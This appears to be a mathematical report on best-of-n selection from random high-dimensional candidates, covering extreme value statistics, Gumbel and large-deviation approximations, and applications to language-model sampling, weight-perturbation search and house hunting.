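# Best-of-n selection from random candidates in high dimensions

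## The selection problem and the background it needs

Best-of-n selection is a search method that draws n candidates at random, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The searcher can use it without knowing how to construct a good candidate, as long as they can recognise one. In machine learning, it is a standard way to use extra computation to improve output. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes the version for language models. The model writes N responses to a prompt independently, a second model (the reward model) scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. Each extra response takes more computation and tends to bring a smaller improvement than the last.

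Predicting how good the winner will be draws on extreme value statistics, the study of the largest or smallest of many random quantities. When each candidate is a long list of numbers, it also draws on high-dimensional geometry, where everyday intuition about lengths and angles fails.

### The model

The candidates x_1, ..., x_n are random vectors with d coordinates. In the basic model, the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A good candidate is one that fits another vector t, called the hidden target. The candidates are drawn without using t, but the scorer can measure how well each one fits it. The score is usually the inner product x·t, the sum over all coordinates of x's entry times t's entry, or else the negative squared distance −|x − t|². The overlap between a candidate and the target is the cosine of the angle between them, x·t / (|x||t|). The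 selection gain is the winner's expected score minus the expected score of a single random candidate.

House hunting is an example of this selection problem. In a model from Liang (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, each house is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, and the family's ideal house is the centre of a ball of radius 1. The family visits m houses drawn uniformly at random from the ball and buys the one closest to the ideal. The family may be unable to describe its ideal house, but can tell on a visit how close a house comes to it. Liang applies the same model to hiring, choosing a therapist and finding a partner.

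In machine learning, best-of-n selection can mean adding random noise to all the weights of a trained neural network, testing the altered network, repeating this N times, and keeping the best version. *Neural Thickets* (2026) compared a search of this general kind, called RandOpt, with reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) asked why such a search should work at all in a space of a billion dimensions. In their analysis, the candidates are the random perturbations, and the hidden target is a fixed "useful direction" that the sampler does not know. The change in the network's score is roughly the inner product of the perturbation with this direction, but only for small perturbations. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, they located this linear range around a noise scale of 0.0001.

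Answers from a language model can be modelled in the same way, though with more idealisation. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) represent each answer by a Gaussian vector and its true quality by that vector's inner product with an unknown vector. They offer this as an aid to intuition, not as a realistic model of language. They mainly study proxy scores, which can be measured but agree only partly with the true score. In this report, "score" means the true score until proxy scores are discussed separately.

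### The distribution of a maximum

Scoring reduces each candidate, however many coordinates it has, to a single number. Let F(s) be the probability that one random candidate scores at most s. The best of n scores is at most s exactly when all n of them are, and for independent candidates the probabilities multiply:

P(max at most s) = F(s)^n

This is exact for every n and every F, as Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) point out in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*. It requires independence, because if the scores tend to rise and fall together, their joint probability no longer splits into a product.

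Liang works through the simplest case, a house with one attribute, whose value is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with the ideal at 0. A house lies farther than r from the ideal with probability 1 − r, so all m houses do with probability (1 − r)^m. Integrating this probability over r from 0 to 1 gives the expected distance of the best house from the ideal, 1/(m + 1). This distance is 1/2 after one visit, 1/10 after nine, and 1/100 after ninety-nine.

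The rank F(s) of a score s is the share of the population that scores lower. Jacobson and colleagues note that the rank of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1 whenever the scores vary continuously. The rank of the best of n candidates is therefore at most u with probability u^n, and its average is n/(n + 1). So the best of 100 candidates beats about 99 percent of the population on average, whatever the score measures.

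This gives the quantile rule: the winner sits near the top 1/n of the score distribution. "Near" has a definite meaning. For large n, the winner lands inside the top 1/n about 63 percent of the time, and inside the top 3/n about 95 percent of the time. To turn the rule into a score, find the value a_n that a random candidate exceeds with probability 1/n:

n (1 − F(a_n)) = 1

Majumdar and colleagues use this equation to define the typical maximum. For normally distributed scores, the typical best of 100 is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the typical best of 1,000 is about 3.09 above. For very large n, the value grows like sqrt(2 ln n). Pass-or-fail scores are an exception because many candidates tie. For these scores, the useful number is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n if each passes with probability p.

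The dimension d can affect the winner only through F, because d does not appear in the selection rule. Finding F requires knowing how the length and direction of a random vector are distributed.

### Length and angle in high dimensions

The squared length of a candidate is the sum of the squares of its d independent coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation sqrt(2d), which is small relative to d when d is large. The length itself is therefore about sqrt(d), with a standard deviation of about 0.7 that does not grow with the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every candidate has a length between 98 and 102. Vershynin calls this the thin shell phenomenon in *High-Dimensional Probability* and proves it for a wide class of light-tailed coordinates, including normal ones. Candidates rarely fall near the origin, even though the Gaussian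 density is highest there, because the region near the origin has almost no volume.

"Nearly constant" here means constant relative to the length, and the difference can matter. Expanding the squared-distance score gives

−|x − t|² = 2 x·t − |x|² − |t|²

If all candidates had the same length, ranking them by distance to the target or by inner product with it would pick the same winner. But for Gaussian candidates, |x|² has a standard deviation of about sqrt(2d). When the target also has a length of about sqrt(d), this variation accounts for a third of the variance of the distance score, and the two rankings can pick different winners.

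To find the angle, we can rotate the axes so that the target lies along the first one. The overlap is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same mean, so each has mean 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/sqrt(d) in size, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. That size is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, where the angle is typically within about half a degree of a right angle.

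Large overlaps are extremely rare in high dimensions. Vershynin proves that the chance of an overlap of r or more is at most 2 exp(−d r²/2), so in 10,000 dimensions fewer than one candidate in 10^21 has an overlap of 0.1 or more. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the overlap, which is proportional to (1 − r²)^((d−3)/2). Their plots show that the distribution of the rescaled angle is very close to normal from about five dimensions on.

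The score x·t is a sum of independent normal terms, one per coordinate, with variances t_1², ..., t_d². It is therefore exactly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |t|, whether d is ten or a billion. So high dimension alone does not rule out random search, even though a random perturbation in a billion dimensions is typically within two thousandths of a degree of a right angle to the useful direction.

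Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko resolve the conflict by writing the score, an inner product, as |t| times the candidate's length times the overlap. The length grows like sqrt(d) and the overlap shrinks like 1/sqrt(d), so the two cancel. The angle is therefore the wrong measure when the inner product is what matters. The winner is still nearly perpendicular to the target. Selection has pushed it along t but left it an ordinary random vector in every direction perpendicular to t. In the neural network, a search for one skill therefore does not, on average, move an unrelated skill either way, and the typical accidental movement does not grow with N.

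Yu and colleagues give a version for Gaussian candidates whose coordinates have unequal variances or are correlated. The expected best score is the standard deviation of the candidates along the target times the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, so spread in other directions does not affect it.

The cancellation depends on letting candidates get longer as d grows. If their length is fixed at L, the score's standard deviation is L|t|/sqrt(d), which shrinks as d grows. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove a result of this kind for searches inside a chosen subspace, where adding useless dimensions at a fixed step length weakens the signal. Whether higher dimension hurts random search can therefore depend on how the candidates are scaled. The target's length also matters. If t has d independent coordinates of variance 1, then |t| is about sqrt(d), and for candidates whose length is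 also about sqrt(d), so is the spread of the scores. The score per dimension, x·t/d, then has a spread of only 1/sqrt(d).

### Three sizes of pool

Whether a pool is large depends on its logarithm compared with the dimension. The house hunt shows why. In a ball of d dimensions, the share of houses within distance r of the centre is r^d, so the quantile rule puts the best of n houses where n r^d = 1, at the distance

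r = n^(−1/d) = exp(−(ln n)/d)

The best of 100 houses lies about 0.01 from the ideal if houses have one attribute, and about 0.955 away if they have 100. With 100 attributes, a single random house typically lies about 0.99 away. The formula for the best house's distance depends only on the ratio of ln n to d, where n is the number of houses and d is the number of attributes.

Suppose first that n stays fixed while d grows. With Gaussian candidates and the inner product as the score, a larger pool helps by the same amount in every dimension. Going from two candidates to four, for example, raises the expected best score from 0.56|t| to 1.03|t|. But when measured by angle or distance, the improvement fades as d grows. Liang proves that, as the number of attributes grows, the expected distance to the better of two houses approaches the expected distance to a single random one.

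The pool can also grow while ln n remains small compared with d. A fixed n is strictly a special case, but it needs separate treatment because formulas for large n are inaccurate for a handful of candidates. As the pool grows, the best score rises slowly. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) derives an overlap of about sqrt(2 ln n)/sqrt(d) for the best of n random directions. For a million perturbations of a billion weights, the overlap is less than 0.0002. For any pool that someone could draw and test against the full weights of a modern language model, ln n is small compared with d, so a larger pool improves the best score but leaves the winner almost at right angles to the target.

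In the exponential regime, n = exp(alpha d) with alpha fixed, so ln n grows in proportion to d. As d grows, the winner's overlap approaches sqrt(1 − exp(−2 alpha)), a constant between 0 and 1, instead of fading. Cai and colleagues prove the matching result for the closest pair among n random directions, with exp(−4 beta) in place of exp(−2 alpha), where beta is the limit of (ln n)/d. The exponent doubles because n directions form about n²/2 pairs, a number whose logarithm is about 2 ln n. Predicting scores in this regime requires a rate function, which describes how fast the probability of an extreme score falls as d grows.

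A larger pool can now change the winner's direction, but only if n grows by a factor exponential in d. Doubling n raises alpha by just 0.69/d. To expect a winner with overlap 0.5, a searcher needs about 17 candidates in 10 dimensions, about 20 million in 100, and about 10^64 in 1,000. These figures come from putting the exact density of the overlap into the quantile rule.

*Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) describes exponential growth of the pool as the transition between slower and faster growth. Cai and colleagues show that if the pool grows faster than this, so that ln n grows faster than d, the smallest angle between two of the directions goes to zero. The same happens when the dimension is fixed and the pool keeps growing, as in the one-attribute house hunt.

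For a single search, with one n and one d, the regimes are guides rather than sharp classes. A pool of 1,000 random directions is very large in 10 dimensions, where the quantile rule gives a best overlap of about 0.82, but small in 10,000 dimensions, where the best overlap is about 0.03.

### What there is to predict

Someone planning a search wants to know the winner's typical score, which the quantile rule gives once F is known. The planner also needs to know how much that score varies between trials, because most people run a given search only once. Since more candidates take more money or time, the planner must also estimate the gain from enlarging the pool, which is the expected best score in the larger pool minus the expected best score in the smaller one.

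These quantities can differ greatly. In the one-attribute house hunt, the best of nine houses is on average 0.1 from the ideal, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A tenth visit reduces the average distance by about 0.009. The variation due to luck in a single search is therefore about ten times the benefit of the extra visit, so a family comparing its result with a neighbour's could not tell which of them had looked at more houses.

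## Estimating the best score from a moderate number of candidates

The quantile rule places the best score near a_n, the score that a random candidate exceeds with probability 1/n. For normally distributed scores, a_n has a simple approximate formula, which assumes that the candidates are independent and that log n is well below the dimension. Selection gains less when candidates resemble one another. Let σ be the standard deviation of one candidate's score, which in the basic model is the target's length |t|. The average candidate scores 0, so the expected best score is also the selection gain. Since σ only scales the scores, we can study the largest of n standard normal variables and multiply by σ.

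### The typical best score

For a standard normal variable Z and a large z, the chance of exceeding z is approximately

P(Z > z) ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z sqrt(2π))

Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

z²/2 + ln z + (1/2) ln(2π) = ln n

For large n, the first term on the left dominates. Dropping the other two leaves z = sqrt(2 ln n), the leading approximation. To improve it, put this value into the ln z term and solve again, which gives z² = 2 ln n − ln ln n − ln 4π. Taking the square root to first order gives

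a_n ≈ sqrt(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2 sqrt(2 ln n))

For a million candidates, the leading term is 5.26 and the correction is −0.49. Their sum, 4.77, is close to the true value of a_n, 4.75. The correction shrinks very slowly, from −0.60 for a thousand candidates to −0.49 for a million, so no realistic pool is large enough to ignore it.

### The spread around it

The same approximation shows how far the winner's score varies between trials. Consider a score slightly above the typical one, z = a_n + y/a_n. Then

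z²/2 = a_n²/2 + y + y²/(2 a_n²)

When a_n is large, the last term is small, so raising y by 1 divides the chance of exceeding z by about e. Each candidate therefore exceeds z with probability of about e^(−y)/n, and the chance that none of them does is

(1 − e^(−y)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−y))

The limit is the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its mean is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and its variance is π²/6. For large n, a_n in the denominator can be replaced by sqrt(2 ln n), so the best score is approximately

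σ (a_n + G / sqrt(2 ln n))

where G is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The second term is the Gumbel fluctuation. Its variance is σ² π²/(12 ln n). A limit for the distribution does not by itself guarantee the same limit for the variance, but Nair (1981), in *Asymptotic Distribution and Moments of Normal Extremes*, established rates of convergence for the moments as well.

The table gives the expected best score in units of σ. The last column adds the mean of the Gumbel fluctuation to the corrected formula.

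| Candidates | Expected best score | sqrt(2 ln n) | With the correction | With the correction and the Gumbel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.37 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.12 | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 3.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.77 | 4.88 |

The expected values for 10 and 100 candidates come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which lists them for every pool size up to 200. The last two values come from numerical integration in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014). The value for 1,000 candidates comes from the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4, which Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues fitted for pools of up to 100 million in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

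The leading term alone is too high by 0.4 to 0.6 throughout the table. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it to estimate the expected maximum "unless n is fantastically large". Instead, they propose the score that a random candidate exceeds with probability 0.56/n, where 0.56 is e to the power of minus Euler's constant. This gives 3.86 for 10,000 candidates and 4.87 for a million.

They also simulated a problem where the overestimate matters. Among 10,000 noisy measurements, 60 contained a real signal of about three standard deviations. A standard rule accepts only measurements above sqrt(2 ln n), because pure noise rarely gets that high. It found about 6 of the 60 signals on average. Lowering the threshold to roughly the median of the largest of 10,000 noise values raised that to nearly 14, though with looser control of false discoveries. Someone who judges the best candidate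 from a search against sqrt(2 ln n) makes the same mistake and will often dismiss a good candidate as luck.

The variance formula does better, predicting standard deviations of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.24 for pools of ten, a thousand and a million. A second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues, fitted to the standard deviation, gives 0.59, 0.35 and 0.25. Larger pools therefore give better and more predictable winners, but predictability improves slowly. Going from ten candidates to a million only reduces the standard deviation to about 40% of its original value.

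### How slowly the Gumbel limit sets in

Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, measured the error of the Gumbel approximation by the largest gap between the true cumulative probability and the Gumbel one. He proved that, even with the best choice of centre and scale, this gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of candidates, for example from a thousand to a million.

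The slow rate comes from the term y²/(2 a_n²) that the derivation dropped, which is about y²/(4 ln n). The Gumbel limit requires the logarithm of the tail probability to be linear, but for a normal variable it follows a parabola. Changing the centre and scale shifts or tilts the line without bending it, so an error of order 1/ln n remains.

The choice of constants still matters for realistic pool sizes. Hall used the exact solution of the approximate tail equation above as the centre. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, used the true a_n as the centre and a_n/(1 + a_n²) as the scale. For 1,000 candidates, they computed a largest error of about 0.053 with Hall's constants and 0.015 with their own. With Hall's constants, the error falls to 0.015 only when the pool reaches about 10 billion candidates.

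The usual textbook constants, the corrected formula for a_n and the scale 1/sqrt(2 ln n), have a larger worst-case error than Hall's once n is large enough. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, proved that the textbook constants' error is asymptotically (ln ln n)²/(16 e ln n). But the textbook constants can be more accurate in the upper tail, which matters most for estimating how likely an exceptional winner is. Zhu and Xiao, in *Improved Convergence Rates of Normal Extremes*, simulated the squared maximum and found that the textbook constants fit this tail better than Hall's for samples of up to 100,000.

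Even a small error in the centre can be serious, because it matters relative to the width of the distribution, which shrinks as n grows. Zarfaty, Barkai and Kessler (2020), in *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics*, suggest keeping the error below about a tenth of the width. For 1,000 candidates, the textbook centre is too high by only 0.026, but this is about 9 percent of the width. Their remedy includes applying the Gumbel limit to the square of the score, whose tail is much closer to a pure exponential. The approximation then works well for pools as small as 50. Zhu and Xiao transform the squared maximum further, which reduces the error to order 1/(ln n)³.

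For independent normal scores, a searcher can calculate the distribution of the best score exactly, without the Gumbel limit. The best of n scores is below z with probability Φ(z)^n, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. The score that the best candidate stays below with probability p is therefore the z that solves Φ(z) = p^(1/n). Grossmann computed that the best of 1,000 lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95 percent of trials. The Gumbel formula with textbook constants gives 2.77 to 4.11, which is good enough for most planning.

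Further into the upper tail, the Gumbel formula becomes unreliable. The chance that the best of 1,000 exceeds 5 is about 1 in 3,500, but the formula gives about 1 in 1,100. It overestimates the chance of extreme scores because it omits the y² term, which is no longer small at that distance. Zapata (2025) derives large-deviation estimates for the Gaussian maximum that are more accurate in this tail.

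### The gain from doubling the pool

The Gumbel limit remains useful for seeing how the result depends on n. Doubling the pool doubles the expected number of candidates above any given score, from e^(−y) to 2e^(−y). This has the same effect as lowering y by ln 2, so the whole distribution of the best score moves up by about

σ ln 2 / sqrt(2 ln n)

Differentiating the leading term with respect to ln n gives the same answer. The formula is accurate even for small pools. Going from 10 candidates to 20 raises the expected best score by 0.33σ, and the formula gives 0.32σ. Going from 100 to 200 raises it by 0.24σ, and the formula gives 0.23σ. At a million candidates, doubling the pool adds only about 0.13σ.

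The average gain from doubling the number of candidates, n, and the standard deviation of the best score both shrink like 1/sqrt(ln n). Their ratio approaches ln 2 · sqrt(6)/π, or about 0.54, so doubling a large pool raises the best score by about half its standard deviation on average.

Suppose one searcher draws n candidates and a second draws 2n from the same distribution. The best of all 3n candidates is equally likely to be any of them, so the second searcher has it with probability 2/3. This holds exactly for any continuous distribution and any n.

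The more candidates there already are, the larger the multiple needed to raise the expected best score by a fixed amount. A gain of one σ takes about 50 times as many candidates when starting from 1,000, and about 250 times as many when starting from a million.

### Scores that are only approximately normal

The inner product with a fixed target is exactly normal when the candidates are Gaussian. Other scores, such as the squared distance or an inner product with candidates whose coordinates are not Gaussian, are sums of d terms that approach a normal distribution only as d grows. The central limit theorem ensures that typical scores are close to normal for large d, but the best score comes from the far tail, where the approximation is worst.

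To see how large d must be, write the standardised score as (y_1 + ... + y_d)/sqrt(d), where the y_i are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Assume also that their tails fall at least exponentially. Cramér's classical expansion for such sums compares their tail with that of a normal variable Z:

P(score > z) ≈ P(Z > z) · exp( κ3 z³/(6 sqrt(d)) + (κ4 − 3κ3²) z⁴/(24 d) + ... )

Here κ3 is the skewness of one term, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, and κ4 is its excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. The expansion requires z to be small compared with sqrt(d). The winner has z of about sqrt(2 ln n), so ln n must be small compared with d.

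Near the typical best score, the normal tail falls by a factor of e each time z rises by about 1/z. Adding a small amount c to the exponent therefore moves the winner by about c/z. For skewed terms, the shift is

κ3 z²/(6 sqrt(d)) ≈ κ3 ln n / (3 sqrt(d))

Whether this shift matters depends on the accuracy required. Relative to the typical best score, sqrt(2 ln n), the shift is of order sqrt(ln n/d), so the leading term is right whenever ln n is much smaller than d. Relative to the Gumbel spread, 1/sqrt(2 ln n), the shift is of order sqrt((ln n)³/d), so (ln n)³ must be much smaller than d to predict the best score with an error smaller than its random variation.

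If the terms are symmetric, κ3 is zero and the leading correction comes from the kurtosis. It shifts the best score by κ4 z³/(24 d), which is of order (ln n)²/d relative to the Gumbel spread, so the shift is negligible on that scale when (ln n)² is much smaller than d.

For a million candidates, (ln n)² is about 191 and (ln n)³ is about 2,640, so a thousand dimensions are enough for symmetric terms but not for strongly skewed ones.

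For the squared-distance score, suppose the target has length sqrt(d). Rotating the axes so that every coordinate of the target equals 1 turns the score into a sum of d identically distributed terms −(x_i − 1)², where x_i is the candidate's i-th coordinate. Each term has a skewness of about −2.18. With 1,000 dimensions and a million candidates, the formula lowers the normal approximation's estimate of the typical best score from 4.75 to 4.49 standard deviations. A more precise tail calculation gives 4.51. The normal approximation's error is about as large as the variation in the best score from one trial to the next. It overestimates the best score because a candidate's squared distance from the target has a long tail on the far side and a short one on the near side.

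### A million directions in 1,000 dimensions

The overlap is a symmetric score, so a million candidates in 1,000 dimensions should be within reach of the normal approximation. By Brito's leading formula, the best overlap is

sqrt(2 ln n / d) = sqrt(27.6/1,000) ≈ 0.166

In *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, Zhang (2015) proved that this formula is correct to leading order when ln n is small compared with d. He used the absolute value of the overlap, which for large pools is nearly the same as doubling the number of candidates.

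The estimate of 0.166 is too high. Replacing sqrt(2 ln n) with the exact expected maximum of a million normal variables, 4.86, lowers it to 0.154. Replacing the normal distribution with the exact distribution of the overlap lowers it only to 0.153. The standard deviation of the winner's overlap is about 0.008, so the leading formula is off by more than one and a half standard deviations and the normal approximation by about a tenth of one. Nearly all the error comes from the missing logarithmic correction. The exponential-regime formula also omits this correction and gives 0.165.

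Zhang also derived a Gumbel limit for the squared overlap, with constants that adapt to the dimension, so it holds for any relative sizes of n and d. Squaring removes the sign, and halving n in his formulas to correct for this again gives about 0.153. His centring constant contains a term of order (ln n)²/d relative to the Gumbel spread, which agrees with the condition for symmetric scores.

An error of this size matters little in a scaling law but can matter in a numerical prediction. Brito applies the leading formula to a model neuron that starts from random weights and learns one of K hidden features. The neuron's starting overlap with the nearest feature determines the learning time, which for symmetric features scales as the inverse fourth power of the overlap. With a million features and 1,000 inputs, the leading formula overstates the overlap by about 9 percent, which would make the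 predicted learning time about 28 percent too short.

The same calculation applies to spurious correlations, which were Zhang's main concern. The correlation between two variables is the overlap of their lists of measurements after subtracting the means, which removes one dimension. A researcher who compares an outcome measured in 1,001 people with a million unrelated Gaussian variables should therefore expect the strongest positive correlation to be about 0.15.

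## Estimating the best score when the pool grows exponentially with dimension

The normal approximation and Cramér's corrections to it work while ln n is small compared with d. If n = exp(alpha d), the best score, measured in standard deviations, grows like sqrt(d). Every correction is then proportional to d, like the main term, so keeping only the first few no longer works. Large deviations theory, the study of events whose probability falls exponentially, replaces the whole series with a single function.

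This regime is feasible when the dimension is modest. A billion candidates give alpha = 0.1 in about 200 dimensions and alpha = 1 in about 20.

### Cramér's theorem

Suppose a candidate's total score S is a sum of d independent terms with the same distribution, and let y be one such term. Define

Λ(λ) = ln E[exp(λy)]

For any positive λ, a total of at least dm makes exp(λS) at least exp(λdm). A non-negative variable exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so

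P(S ≥ dm) ≤ exp(−d (λm − Λ(λ)))

The tightest bound comes from the λ that makes the exponent as large as possible. Call this value λ*, and define the rate function

I(m) = max over λ of (λm − Λ(λ))

By Cramér's theorem, this bound has the right exponent. For any m above the mean, −(1/d) ln P(S ≥ dm) approaches I(m) as d grows.

To see why, we can multiply the probability of each value of y by exp(λ*y) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This "tilted" distribution favours high values and has mean m, so a total near dm is typical under it. Converting back to the original distribution multiplies the probability of an outcome with total S by exp(dΛ(λ*) − λ*S), which is about exp(−d I(m)) when S is near dm.

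For a standard normal term, Λ(λ) = λ²/2, so λ* = m and I(m) = m²/2. In general, λ* is the slope of the rate function at m. The theorem requires E[exp(λy)] to be finite for some positive λ. With heavier tails, a single very large term can produce a high total, and the probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

### Where the winner lands

The expected number of candidates that score at least m per dimension is n times the probability for one candidate. Ignoring factors that change more slowly than exponentially, this is

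exp(d (alpha − I(m)))

Let m* be the score at which I(m*) = alpha. Above m*, the exponent is negative, so the expected count goes to zero as d grows. The chance that any candidate scores that high is at most the expected count, so the winner almost never scores noticeably above m*.

Below m*, the expected count grows exponentially. For independent candidates, the variance of the count is at most its mean, so when the mean is large, the standard deviation is small relative to it and the count is almost always close to the mean. This means the large average doesn't come from just a few trials with enormous counts, and good candidates usually exist. The winner's score per dimension therefore converges to m*.

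In *Derrida's random energy models*, Kistler (2014) uses this comparison of mean and variance, called the second moment method, because it extends to dependent scores. A direct argument also works when the scores are independent. If each candidate succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−np).

The cutoff is sharp even in 100 dimensions. With normal scores and alpha = 0.5, m* is 1. The formula gives an expected count of about 13,000 candidates with scores above 0.9 per dimension, but only about 1/36,000 with scores above 1.1 per dimension.

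### Gaussian inner products and the random energy model

Give the target length sqrt(d), so that the score x·t has variance d. The rate function is then m²/2, and the best score per dimension is

m* = sqrt(2 alpha)

This is the leading formula for moderate pools, sqrt(2 ln n), divided by sqrt(d). The same formula holds in both regimes because these scores are exactly normal in every dimension.

Physicists know this case as the random energy model. Bernard Derrida introduced it in the 1980s as a simplified model of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. The model has 2^N configurations, each with an independent Gaussian energy of variance N. Finding the highest energy is a best-of-n problem with d = N and alpha = ln 2, so the maximum is about sqrt(2 ln 2) N, or 1.177N.

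Kistler also derives the next term, which lowers the estimated maximum by ln N/(2 sqrt(2 ln 2)). For N = 100, the leading term is 117.7 and the corrected value is 115.8. On average, one configuration has an energy above 114.9. The difference between this level and the corrected value stays constant as N grows.

Kistler shows that the highest energies, measured from the typical maximum, approach a Poisson process whose density falls like exp(−1.177x). The maximum therefore has a Gumbel fluctuation with a standard deviation of about 1.09, however large N is. The second-highest energy is 0.85 below the maximum on average.

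For other continuous scores that are sums of independent terms, λ* replaces 1.177. Doubling the pool adds about ln 2/λ* to the winner's total score, and the Gumbel standard deviation is about 1.28/λ*. The gain from doubling is therefore about 0.54 standard deviations, as for moderate pools. The winner's total score grows in proportion to d while its spread stays bounded, so the score per dimension becomes very predictable.

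### Directions on a sphere

The overlap is not a sum of independent terms, so Cramér's theorem does not apply to it directly. The exact density, proportional to (1 − r²)^((d−3)/2), gives the rate function instead:

I(r) = −(1/2) ln(1 − r²)

Setting this equal to alpha confirms the limit given earlier for the best overlap:

r* = sqrt(1 − exp(−2 alpha))

For small r, the rate function is close to r²/2, so the Gaussian formula is a good approximation. But at alpha = 1 it gives an overlap of 1.41, which is impossible for a cosine; the true limit is 0.93.

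The Gaussian formula is still correct for the inner product at alpha = 1, because a candidate's length has no upper limit. The winner by inner product has a component of 1.41 sqrt(d) along the target and a perpendicular component of typical size, about sqrt(d), so its overlap is only 0.82. Ranking the same pool by overlap would find a candidate with an overlap of 0.93, so the choice of score matters much more here than in a moderate pool.

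A single formula covers every rate of growth. Zhang proves that the best absolute overlap, divided by sqrt(1 − n^(−2/(d−1))), approaches 1 as n grows, uniformly over all dimensions from two upwards. His three regimes follow from the limit of (ln n)/d:

| Limit of (ln n)/d | Best overlap with one target | Overlap of the closest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Goes to 0, like sqrt(2 ln n/d) | Goes to 0, like sqrt(4 ln n/d) |
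| A positive constant alpha | sqrt(1 − exp(−2 alpha)) | sqrt(1 − exp(−4 alpha)) |
| Infinity | Goes to 1 | Goes to 1 |

The last column gives the result of Cai and colleagues for all pairs among n directions. They also find that the limiting distribution of the squared overlap already shifts by a constant within the slowest regime, once ln n is of order sqrt(d). This agrees with the condition for symmetric scores in moderate pools, where (ln n)² had to be small compared with d.

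Their simulations show why the choice of regime matters for a finite pool. With 50 directions in 30 dimensions, the smallest angle between two directions did not follow the fixed-dimension law, under which it shrinks to zero. Fifty directions is a small pool, but (ln n)/d is already 0.13. The exponential-regime formula for pairs gives a largest overlap of about 0.64, which a logarithmic correction lowers to 0.615.

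Spacing the candidates carefully, rather than drawing them at random, cannot improve the leading formula. Zhang's upper bound applies to any set of n directions, provided that the target's direction is uniformly random and independent of them. When n and d are both large, the best overlap almost never exceeds sqrt(1 − n^(−2/(d−1))). The directions within a given angle of a candidate form a cap on the sphere, and all caps of that angle have the same area, so n caps can cover at most n times the area of one. Careful spacing brings the covered area closer to this limit by reducing the area that caps share.

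### Vectors of plus and minus ones

Let every coordinate of the candidates and the target be +1 or −1, with each candidate's signs chosen by fair coin flips. The natural score is the fraction p of coordinates where a candidate agrees with the target, so the overlap is 2p − 1.

The number of sign vectors that agree with the target in exactly pd places is the binomial coefficient "d choose pd". For large d, this is 2^(d H(p)) up to slower factors, where H is the binary entropy:

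H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

There are 2^d sign vectors in total, so a random candidate reaches an agreement p above one half with probability of about 2^(−d(1−H(p))). The quantile rule then gives

H(p) = 1 − log2(n)/d

The solution above one half is the winner's agreement fraction. When n reaches 2^d, the entropy is zero and p is 1. The pool is then as large as the set of possible vectors, and larger pools cannot improve the limit.

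The table compares the limiting overlaps with the Gaussian formula.

| alpha | sqrt(2 alpha) | Directions on a sphere | Plus-or-minus-one vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.426 | 0.440 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.795 | 0.904 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0.930 | 1 |

At alpha = 0.01, the distribution of the coordinates makes almost no difference to the best score. By alpha = 0.5, the best sign vector scores well above the best direction on a sphere, because there are only finitely many sign vectors to search.

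### How many candidates a given score requires

The formula for m* predicts the winner's score well in high dimensions, but using it to find the pool size n needed for a given score is much less accurate. The rate function omits the prefactor, a factor in front of the exponential that changes the required n in direct proportion.

The tilted distribution supplies this factor. Under it, S has mean dm and variance dV, where V is the variance of one tilted term. By the central limit theorem, the density of S just above dm is about 1/sqrt(2πdV). Converting back to the original distribution multiplies this density by exp(−d I(m)) and by exp(−λ*(S − dm)). The second factor dies away over a distance of about 1/λ*, across which the tilted density hardly changes. Integrating over all totals above dm gives

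P(S ≥ dm) ≈ exp(−d I(m)) / (λ* sqrt(2πdV))

Bahadur and Rao proved this result in 1960. Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády state in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (2012) that the formula's relative error is of order 1/sqrt(d), or 1/d if the terms have a density. For normal scores, λ* = m and V = 1, so the formula becomes the normal tail approximation used for moderate pools.

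Setting n times this probability equal to 1 gives a corrected score per dimension:

m ≈ m* − ln(λ* sqrt(2πdV)) / (λ* d)

The correction shrinks like (ln d)/d. For the random energy model with N = 100, it lowers the predicted maximum from 117.7 to 114.9. But ignoring the prefactor underestimates the required pool size n by a factor that grows like sqrt(d).

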